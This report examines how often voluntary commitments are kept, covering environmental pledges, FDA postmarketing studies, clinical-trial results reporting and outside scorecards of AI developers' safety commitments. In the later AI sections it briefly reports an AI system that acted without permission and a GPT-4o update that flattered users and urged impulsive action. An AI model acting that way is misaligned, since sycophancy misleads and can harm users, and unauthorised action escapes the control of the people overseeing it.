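Evaluations of voluntary programmes usually compare companies that signed with companies that didn't, but companies choose whether to sign, so the two groups may already differ. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of government-run voluntary programmes, reports that companies that join tend to be larger, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation than those that stay out. Such companies have more to gain from goodwill. They may also still have cheap improvements to make, which a careless evaluator would credit to the programme.

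Other schemes attract companies that were already doing well. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* studied thousands of American factories and found that those adopting ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires independent certification, were cleaner to begin with and then improved further. The companies with 2020 climate targets also had better environmental scores than other companies reporting to CDP, and they invested more in cutting emissions. Their 61% success rate may therefore be higher than less committed companies would achieve.

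Companies may also keep a pledge because its target was easy. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?*, an article in Resources, reports that they had fulfilled most of these commitments by 2000. Only the cement industry had enough historical data for researchers to check whether the promise had changed anything. Its fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate as over the previous two decades.

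An American programme called 33/50 looks even more successful, but it did not cause all of the cuts counted towards its target. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and releases fell well below the target levels. The agency measured the cuts from 1988, so they included reductions made before the programme began, and an international treaty and a new clean air law forced some of them. Several studies credited the programme with part of the decline, but one that left out two chemicals covered by the treaty found that participation led to higher emissions.

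When researchers find that a voluntary programme helped, the effect is usually modest. In the case studies in Resources, the effect was less than 10% for energy and climate programmes, and more typically about 5%. Coglianese and Nash likewise found small benefits at best. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled results covering more than 30,000 firms and found that non-participants performed 7.7% better than participants, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). That gap doesn't prove that the programmes did harm, because the firms that join tend to differ from those that don't.

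The same caution applies to AI. A developer that was hiring outsiders to attack its models before July 2023 could keep the first White House commitment without changing anything. Outside scores of how well AI companies keep their commitments may describe the companies' conduct accurately, but they can't show what the companies would have done if they hadn't signed.

### The case for pledges

Even a 5% cut in a country's energy use is worth having, and a government may have no quick alternative. Coglianese and Nash note that officials can often set up a voluntary programme without waiting for a legislature, and that companies know better than regulators where they can make cheap improvements. According to Resources, such programmes can also be useful when a law lacks political support or would take years to put into effect, but not when a government wants major changes in behaviour.

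Pledges can also change what companies expect of one another. Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, launched a climate plan in 1997. Its targets had no legal force, but industries came to treat them as binding. By early 2007, its members were on course to hold their emissions at 1990 levels in 2010, though an economic slowdown had helped, so it is hard to say how much the plan contributed. In the United States, Responsible Care brought chemical executives together at meetings where a company that had fallen behind could be embarrassed in front of its peers. King and Lenox found that this wasn't enough to speed up pollution cuts, but judging by the accident figures, it may have helped with safety.

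The strongest argument for pledges may be that they produce records. Jiang and colleagues could count 320 disappeared targets only because companies had spent years answering CDP's questions. AI developers have no equivalent questionnaire in which they report on the same promises every year, so a researcher has to search old web pages to discover that a promise has disappeared.

Voluntary reporting may also lead to compulsory reporting. By April 2025 the European Union and California had both adopted rules requiring many large companies to disclose their emissions. But Jiang and colleagues found that relatively more targets disappeared in countries that already required environmental disclosure, although those laws may not have covered targets specifically. One explanation they offer is that companies under closer scrutiny would rather drop a target quietly than admit missing it.

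Critics worry that pledges delay laws by persuading politicians that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Companies sometimes sign pledges to delay laws, and Coglianese and Nash describe avoiding the cost of regulation as one of the main motives. But the same motive gives a government some leverage. In Germany, after the associations had met most of their targets early, the government pressed them for stricter ones, and they agreed to avoid mandatory rules.

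## What happens to studies promised when a drug is approved?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new medicine, it often still has questions. The trials may have been too short to reveal side effects that develop slowly, or may have included no children. The company therefore promises to keep studying the drug while doctors prescribe it. At the end of September 2024, drug companies had about 2,000 of these studies open.

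An AI developer is in a similar position when it releases a model after limited testing and says it will keep looking for problems. But the drug company, like a dam builder, needed an authority's permission first, and will need it again for its next drug.

Drugmakers rarely run further trials of a new drug for its first approved use if they have made no promise to the FDA, according to research described by Mezher (2019) in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication*.

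### From the promise to the final report

The FDA can set a study when it approves a drug or later. The law requires some of these studies, called "postmarketing requirements", for example to investigate a possible serious risk. Companies agree in writing to others, called "postmarketing commitments", although no law obliges them to. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies. Before that, it could only ask companies to agree to them, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*.

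The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024, which ended on September 30, 2024, describes the rest of the process. Each study should have a schedule with dates for sending the FDA the final plan, finishing the study and sending in the final report. Every year, around the anniversary of the drug's approval, the company must report on the progress of each open study, including any it agreed to do but was not required to. If the FDA approved the drug early, based on a predicted benefit, the company must report about every 180 days on the trial meant to confirm that benefit.

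FDA staff review these reports and record each study's status in a database. The public can search part of it online, and the agency updates that part every three months. Patients can see there whether a study is late, but the agency removes each study from the public site a year after it closes, so after that they can't look up its outcome.

A promised study stays open until the FDA confirms in writing that the company has fulfilled its promise or releases the company from it. A company therefore cannot end its obligation by no longer mentioning it, as many companies did with their climate targets. The FDA may release a company because the study is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful, or because the company has withdrawn the drug.

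A company that misses a date for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show good cause. The FDA can then fine the company or ban the drug from interstate commerce, according to *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. The agency had fined nobody by September 2017, ten years after it gained the power. Mezher searched the FDA's warning letters since 2012 and found one about a late study, sent to Merck over the diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. An FDA spokesperson said the agency gives companies a chance to correct the problem before it takes action.

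### How many studies are on schedule

At the end of fiscal 2024, 70% of the 1,636 open required studies and 80% of the 386 open agreed studies were on schedule. The FDA announced these figures in April 2026, almost 19 months later.

The FDA's definition of "on schedule" is generous. It includes studies that nobody has started, as long as the planned start date hasn't passed. More than half of the required studies counted as on schedule had not started. Without such studies, the share on schedule falls to 52% for required studies and 66% for agreed ones. The definition also includes every study whose final report the FDA has received but not yet accepted, so a study that is three years late becomes "on schedule" again the day its report arrives.

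Other features of the count make companies look worse. A late study remains among the open studies year after year, while one that finishes on time soon leaves. The FDA also measures delay against the original deadline even when it has agreed that the company needs more time, except for studies in children, where an approved extension replaces that deadline.

Some of the information is also out of date, because the FDA relies on the latest information it has when a company doesn't send its annual report. In fiscal 2024 companies failed to send 101 of the 750 annual reports they owed (13%), up from 7% in the FDA's report for fiscal 2022.

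### How many studies companies finish

Following all the studies set in one year better shows how many promises companies eventually keep. By September 2024, companies had had at least six years to work on the studies set in fiscal 2018.

| Status in September 2024 | Required studies set in fiscal 2018 | Agreed studies set in fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled: the FDA accepted the final report | 112 (35%) | 69 (69%) |
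| Released: the FDA ended the obligation | 64 (20%) | 13 (13%) |
| Submitted: the FDA had the final report | 19 (6%) | 6 (6%) |
| Ongoing and on schedule | 33 (10%) | 2 (2%) |
| Not yet due to start | 13 (4%) | 0 |
| Delayed | 75 (24%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 316 | 100 |

Companies were still making progress. Two years earlier they had fulfilled only 27% of the required studies and 56% of the agreed ones. An unfinished study isn't necessarily a broken promise, since 46 of the required studies were on schedule or not yet due to start. The table doesn't show how many of the fulfilled studies were completed on time.

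The released studies are harder to classify. In fiscal 2024 the FDA released companies from 81 required studies, counting both old and new ones. It replaced 19 with revised requirements and dropped the other 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the company had withdrawn the drug. A company that withdraws a drug has no reason to keep testing it. But if a study proves impossible and the drug stays on sale, the question that prompted the study remains unanswered.

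### Why agreed studies do better

Companies fulfilled studies they had agreed to do at about twice the rate of studies they were required to do. This may not mean that voluntary promises work better than legal duties, because the figures for open studies point to another explanation.

| Type of study | Open in September 2024 | Behind schedule | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required: drug's effects in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
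| Required: serious safety risks | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Required: confirming a predicted benefit | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Required: drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All required studies | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |
| All agreed studies | 386 | 79 | 20% |

Just over half of the required studies that are behind schedule are studies in children, which often can't begin until companies have safety results from adults. Excluding studies in children, 23% of required studies are behind schedule, close to the 20% for agreed studies. Companies are late less often with trials to confirm a predicted benefit than with agreed studies. The 18 studies of drugs approved on animal evidence can't begin until the drug is used in an emergency, so they shouldn't count for or against the companies.

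The FDA doesn't break down the fiscal 2018 results this way, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 35% and 69% comes from studies in children. It also doesn't rate how difficult each study is, and companies may be more willing to agree to studies they expect to finish easily.

An agreed study is also much less voluntary than an AI company's pledge. The drug company promises in writing to do a particular study, reports on it every year, and needs the FDA's written acceptance to close it. The FDA can't fine a company for breaking a purely voluntary promise, but it will decide whether to approve the company's future drugs. The 69% is therefore evidence about voluntary promises to a powerful regulator, and only weak evidence about promises to the public.

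### A study with a much higher completion rate

*Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a far more favourable result, which Maximilian Siebert and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open in July 2026. They examined 370 drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023 and found 88 safety or efficacy trials that companies had promised at approval. Companies had completed 76 of these trials (86%) by the end of 2023. The researchers searched for results up to the end of 2025 and found them for 67 of the completed trials, or 76% of the original 88.

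The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of studies. The 88 trials concern only 59 of the 370 drugs. Over roughly the same period, the FDA required almost 2,400 studies, though that total also includes laboratory research and studies of older drugs. In an earlier study cited in *FDA's Unimproved Enforcement*, Wallach and colleagues found that companies had fulfilled 38% of 437 required studies for 97 drugs, close to the FDA's own figure of 35% for fiscal 2018.

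The two measures also differ because a trial is complete when the researchers finish it, but the FDA counts a promise as fulfilled only after it has received and accepted the final report. Some of the drugs had been on sale for only about a year by the end of 2023, so companies could hardly have completed so many trials by then unless a good number were already under way at approval. A company with a half-finished trial is much better placed to keep its promise than one that has yet to recruit a patient.

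Companies published the results of 94% of the completed efficacy trials but only 75% of the safety trials. On ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal register of trials, the shares were 89% and 65%. The gap may exist because a successful efficacy trial can help sell a drug, while a safety trial can give doctors a reason to stop prescribing it. But Siebert and colleagues also point to causes of delay that companies don't fully control, such as recruitment and peer review.

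*Just Half of Postmarketing Commitment Trials are Published* (Mezher, 2019) describes an earlier study by Yale researchers that covered only agreed studies. About half of the clinical trials among them had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Siebert and colleagues also counted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, so their rate would be higher even if companies had behaved the same way.

### The argument over delays

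In 2017 the FDA and its critics drew opposite conclusions from largely the same records. Woloshin and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on studies that the FDA had required, or that companies had agreed to do, in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of these studies, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not begun. FDA officials replied that 88% of required studies were on schedule in 2015.

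Both figures could be right, because a study with a distant deadline can be unfinished but still on schedule. The critics wanted to know how much of the promised evidence had arrived, while the FDA was checking whether companies were late.

The FDA was right that the critics had wrongly counted some studies as "not started." That group included studies that companies had ended early or that the FDA had released them from, and some of these had begun. FDA officials also objected that the critics ignored justified delays, such as when patients are hard to recruit or when doctors change how they treat a disease and the original trial no longer makes sense.

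A good excuse matters when deciding whether to punish a company, but it doesn't help a doctor who still lacks the results six years after approval. Woloshin and colleagues asked the FDA to publish its reasons for releasing companies from required studies, which would let outsiders judge them. They also acknowledged that the agency had improved since 2007 by setting deadlines, clearing much of its backlog and creating the public database.

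*FDA's Unimproved Enforcement* disputes that progress continued. It found that companies had fulfilled or been excused from 72.6% of the required studies set in 2011, but only 52% of those set in 2014. This comparison is weak because both figures come from a single FDA report, so companies had three fewer years to finish the newer studies.

A fairer test is to compare studies of the same age, using the FDA's reports for fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2024.

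| Years since the end of the fiscal year in which the FDA set the studies | Required studies fulfilled by September 2022 | Required studies fulfilled by September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 28% | 27% |
| 4 | 27% | 31% |
| 5 | 44% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% |

Companies were no faster in 2024 than in 2022, and the oldest group had fallen well behind. The pandemic may have disrupted more of the fiscal 2018 studies at a critical stage, but the FDA doesn't examine the cause in its reports.

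In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked reliable, readily accessible data on these studies. The FDA had begun its own review in 2013 and had to correct the status of some studies and delay two annual notices, according to its *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* page.

### The duty to publish trial results

A company can finish a study and satisfy the FDA without telling the public what it found, so the 2007 law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. A sponsor may be a company, a university or an individual researcher. The requirement covers drug and medical device trials before and after approval, except the earliest human trials of a drug and small feasibility tests of a device.

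Sponsors must report results within a year of the last participant's final visit for the trial's main measurement. In some circumstances, they can apply for up to two more years. A journal article doesn't count as reporting. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* says this is justified because journals publish less complete safety data and often let researchers change which results they report after the trial has begun.

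The Bennett Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford, runs a website that names overdue trials. When the site opened in February 2018, campaigners said it would rank the sponsors with the most overdue trials and show how much the FDA could have fined them, according to RAPS (2018), a news service for regulatory professionals.

The site's software downloads the federal register, works out which trials the law covers, and checks whether their sponsors posted results by the deadline. It allows an extra 30 days for administration. If a sponsor has permission to delay, the software assumes the delay lasts the full two years. Working out which trials the law covers is the hardest step, because the register's staff don't publish their list. The Oxford team has to infer it from other details and sometimes gets it wrong. The team still has a great advantage over the students who searched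 for New York's hiring audits, because sponsors must register their trials, so the team can see when results are missing.

### How many sponsors publish

In October 2023, sponsors had posted results for 77.7% of the 19,429 trials then due, according to tracker figures in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. By February 2024, the share was 77.4% of 20,855, as *Worst Pills, Best Pills* reported. The number of trials without results grew from 4,334 to 4,720 over that period. Both percentages include results posted late, so the share posted on time must be lower.

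The FDA's own estimate is less favourable. In April, the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials "highly likely" to be covered had no results on the register, so about 70% did. This doesn't prove that compliance fell after 2024. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that the agency didn't disclose what period it had examined or how many of the trials were of drugs rather than devices. The agency may also have identified the trials differently from the Oxford team.

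Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of hiding unfavourable results. In Al-Faruque (2026), *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, two lawyers who advise sponsors suggested that some sponsors don't know about the duty, while others concentrate on a journal article and forget the deadline. The overall percentage doesn't show how much each explanation contributes, but a reminder should help if forgetting is common.

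Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), an advocacy group, also sent reminders, using the Oxford data to press 39 sponsors with many overdue trials. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). Some sponsors improved notably, while others stayed the same or got worse. UAEM reported no comparison with sponsors it hadn't contacted, so part of this small rise might have happened anyway.

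### What happens after a warning

Before the FDA fines a sponsor, it sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and publish it. A sponsor that still hasn't acted 30 days later may face a fine of up to $15,107 a day, the current maximum according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors*. At that rate, a full year of fines would come to about $5.5 million.

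The agency has seldom escalated to a formal notice. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. Six of the eight entries included a response letter, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice.

Formal notices seem to get the sponsors that receive them to comply. After the first five, UAEM called them highly successful, even though it was campaigning for tougher enforcement. Five cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the FDA chose which sponsors to pursue. The notices don't seem to have prompted other sponsors to publish, since thousands of trials remained overdue.

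UAEM formally asked the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start fining sponsors. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency created a public list of pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement. Sponsors could now face publicity earlier, but they still had little reason to expect a fine.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA tried a much broader approach, messaging over 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials and asking them to comply voluntarily. Citeline noted that the messages also seem to have reached sponsors who had permission to delay or whose results were still under review, so some recipients had probably done nothing wrong.

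The FDA has continued to take formal action on a small scale. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). It had already written to Duchesnay about "potential noncompliance", so the company had a chance to correct the problem before the October letter.

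## How have AI companies scored when outsiders checked their commitments?

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's database of drug studies, so outsiders checking developers' records have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. Researchers and campaign groups have done this for the White House and Seoul commitments, and have also graded companies on their general safety practices.

### How the White House study worked

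The White House commitments don't specify how much a company has to do, so Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 phrases and turned each into a yes-or-no question. They answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signatories, for a total of 480 judgments. They based the method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on openness.

The researchers used only documents that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside tests, so each company controlled the evidence that could earn it points. After collecting the main documents by hand, they ran a standard query for each company and question through Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked the pages it found. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship,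 such as OpenAI's o1.

Two of the researchers separately answered every question, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363 of the 480 questions (76%), and the whole team discussed the other 117 until they settled on an answer to each. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

The promise to reward people who report flaws shows how the scoring worked. The companies had agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The researchers turned each option into a separate question. To score on the second, a company had to show that it had extended an existing programme to its AI.

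Adobe got the point because it had widened its bounty programme to cover Firefly, its image generator. Apple didn't, because it had added only the cloud computers that run its AI features to its programme, not the AI itself. Salesforce had cited its bounty programme as evidence of keeping the commitment but never specified that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point either.

The promise requires a company to do only one of two things, but the researchers scored each as a separate question, which makes the companies look worse than they were. The companies averaged 34% on the two questions, but by the researchers' own scores, eight of the sixteen had done at least one of the two things.

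### What the scores mean

The companies scored 53% on average, although Wang and colleagues give 52% in the abstract of the published version. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and no other company scored above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than fifteen months before.

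The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The researchers give the average score as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among the eleven companies with no points on this commitment but give full marks in their tables.

A company scored zero when there was no public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so a zero doesn't prove that it broke one. IBM, for example, got no points for protecting model weights because, although it sells security services to other businesses, it hadn't clearly disclosed that it used the same practices when training its own models. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed account could help a thief.

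A company could also earn a point without keeping its promise, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Other points required no action. Eight companies made no models that generate audio or images, so the researchers automatically gave them full credit on the four questions about marking such content. Those 32 points are an eighth of all the points awarded. Without these four questions, the average for the sixteen companies falls from 53% to 47%.

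### How companies scored on conduct after release

Thirteen of the 30 questions concern sharing information, rewarding reports of flaws and publishing reports. The researchers' tables give these results:

| Commitment | What the company had to show | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | It belonged to a forum on safety standards | 16 | 100% |
| Sharing information | It shared non-public information with other companies | 9 | 56% |
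| Sharing information | It belonged to a forum that shares sensitive information on risks | 7 | 44% |
| Sharing information | It shared non-public information with a government | 2 | 13% |
| Reports of flaws | It included AI in an existing bounty programme | 7 | 44% |
| Reports of flaws | It set up a bounty, contest or prize for its AI | 4 | 25% |
| Public reporting | It reported what its model can do | 16 | 100% |
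| Public reporting | It reported unsuitable uses | 15 | 94% |
| Public reporting | It reported suitable uses | 12 | 75% |
| Public reporting | It reported the model's limitations | 12 | 75% |
| Public reporting | It reported effects on society, such as bias | 7 | 44% |
| Public reporting | It reported safety tests for severe risks | 5 | 31% |
| Public reporting | It reported the results of attacks on its own model | 5 | 31% |

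Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, the highest of the three commitments, but a company could earn all seven points with documents it issued at release. Every company described what its model could do, which also helps to sell it, but far fewer published test results that might put customers off.

The companies averaged 53% on sharing information. All sixteen got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Excluding that point, the companies earned 29 of the 80 available points (36%) for sharing information and rewarding reports of flaws.

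Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with a government. Both had signed agreements that gave the institute access to their models. The researchers didn't count testimony to the Senate, because the companies hadn't initiated it and it wasn't ongoing.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the two points that Amazon, Anthropic and Google each earned for belonging to the Forum, because it circulates information on risks among its members. But two points add less than seven percentage points to a score, so the members also did better on other questions.

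Eight of the sixteen companies have published their own accounts of how they carried out the commitments, and the researchers didn't always accept them. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required something beyond what was already public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments. Outsiders can check the specific claims on such a page, though the page itself doesn't prove that the company did the work.

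### How many companies met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check than the White House commitments. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline of February 10, 2025. It found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly carried out every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

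A company could publish a framework on time and still be among the ten, because the Seoul text also specifies what a framework should contain. The best record of which companies have published one is *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2025 the list covered the original signatories and four companies that had joined later.

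| What the company had published | Original sixteen | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 10 | 2 |
| A related document only | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| No framework | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

Six of the 16 original signatories therefore had no full framework, which matches the number of F grades. The other ten had probably all published something by the deadline, though xAI's document was still marked as a draft. Judging the four later signatories by the same deadline would be harsh, because the British government added new names to its official list only three days earlier.

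The deadline seems to have prompted companies to act. According to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR's list already had twelve in March. If these are the same twelve, at least seven frameworks appeared in the first three months of the year, around the time they were due.

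In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) named the same twelve companies. xAI had replaced its draft by then, but none of the companies that had missed the deadline had published a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

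*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined all twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it is difficult to tell whether companies have kept them. In its framework, for example, Meta promised protection against hacking only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". An outsider can't show that Meta broke that promise without knowing what the company considered too expensive.

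### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. They used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing.

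Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. They graded against a fixed standard, not against the other companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The two areas shown separately below contain most of the evidence on what companies do after release.

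| Company | Overall grade and score | Previous edition | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | D- |
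| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | D- |

These grades mainly measure safety practice, not whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so their low grades can't reflect a failure to keep them. A company that does little about safety will get much the same grade however much it promised. The reviewers did consider some broken or altered promises, and criticised four of the leading companies for weakening pledges to pause development.

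Some of the evidence also comes from the companies' own answers. The index records whether each Seoul signatory has put its framework into practice. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", citing the company's survey response. xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, and its entry changed to "in progress". The entry may have changed because xAI had done less, or because the institute had lost its main source.

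The entry for Z.ai also changed, from published in the previous edition to not published in the 2026 edition. METR had never listed a framework for the company, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake. If scorers can disagree about whether a document exists, they are likely to find it much harder to judge what happens inside a company.

The index also has newer evidence on information sharing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to a Frontier Model Forum agreement to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had successfully shared such information. It didn't reveal which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported, so outsiders can't check whether any one company kept this promise.

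Governments may learn less from AI companies than the White House scores suggest. OpenAI was one of the two companies that got the point for sharing information with a government, because it had given officials access to its models for testing. Reporting accidents is a separate matter, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in its 2026 survey answers that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

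### Objections to the index

The institute is not neutral on AI risk. It has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's priorities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's own survey. Neither seems to have affected the grades much. Z.ai answered the survey, and its chief executive was the only one of the nine to sign the letter, but the company still got a D for information sharing.

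A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. The top grade, a C+, reflects the reviewers' judgment of how much safety work is enough, and reasonable people could set a different standard. The order of the companies is probably more reliable, because a strict reviewer would tend to mark everyone down. Readers can check the evidence the institute gave the seven reviewers, which it publishes, but they can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because it keeps their individual grades confidential.

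Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Businesses can download its models, adjust them and add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe.

The objection is partly right. One indicator covers whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, and stopping them is very hard once they have their own copy. Outsiders can also test an open model without the company's permission. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral hadn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta and Nvidia had also released models for download and both published frameworks.

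The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what any of the nine companies claim, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It also has difficulty telling a company that does little from one that discloses little. The reviewers didn't always treat missing evidence the same way. When they considered how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found too little evidence to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

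### What a scorecard can establish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead both the White House study and the index, and Anthropic also got the Midas Project's highest grade. The scorers relied on many of the same kinds of company document, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A company that publishes long, detailed reports will tend to do well on every scorecard, whether or not it does more internally.

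Outsiders can firmly establish whether a company kept a promise when the promised act is public, as with the Seoul frameworks. Many of the zeros in the White House study are for acts that companies can do privately, such as sharing information about threats with a government, so we can't treat the 53% average as the share of promises that companies kept.

Scorers have also mostly checked whether a company has a process, not whether the process works. In the White House study, a company got credit for having a bounty programme even if it never fixed the flaws people reported. None of the 30 questions covers whether the company answered people who complained of harm.

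The 2026 index comes closer with a new indicator on how companies responded to serious incidents involving their products. The reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing a case in which its AI acted without permission. But they gave a single grade for current harms, which also covers benchmark results, watermarks, privacy and military use. Alibaba's C- therefore doesn't show how well it treats people after something goes wrong.

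## Do developers re-examine their systems after release?

Developers sometimes change or withdraw a system within days of releasing it, but it is much harder to show that they re-examine their systems when nobody has complained.

A full re-examination has four steps. Something triggers it, such as a date in a policy, a run of complaints or a jump in what the system can do. The developer then tests the system again, decides whether the results are acceptable and, if they aren't, changes the product. Outsiders usually see only the last step. Users notice if a chatbot stops flattering people overnight, but when it stays the same, they can't tell whether the company tested it and found nothing wrong or never tested it at all.

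### Who notices the problem

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 AI failures from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm. It excluded scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes. An organisation's own monitoring had detected only 24 of the failures (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456. In 57.5% of cases there were signs that the system had been recalled, suspended or removed, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

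Neither figure applies to AI developers in general. Faults that a company catches and fixes quickly seldom get into a public database, so 5% is probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge. Companies' internal records can look very different. In the cloud services analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors reported most incidents.

The 57.5% figure depends on software that searched the reports for words about recalls, suspensions and shutdowns. The software could count a news story about campaigners demanding a recall even if the company refused, and it could miss a case where a company quietly switched off a feature. The researchers did not compare the software's classifications with experts' judgments, so the size of the error is unknown.

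They also found at least partial compliance with the European Union's rule on monitoring after release in 87.5% of the internally detected failures, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective single improvement an organisation can make. They may be right, but this comparison can't show it, because they judged compliance partly by looking for words about monitoring and partly by how the failure came to light. Detecting a failure internally therefore counted as evidence of compliance. The EU adopted the law only in June 2024, so organisations whose failures came earlier weren't breaking it.

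The study supports the narrower claim that when the public hears about an AI failure, someone outside the company has usually noticed it first.

### Four days in April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT chatbot, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

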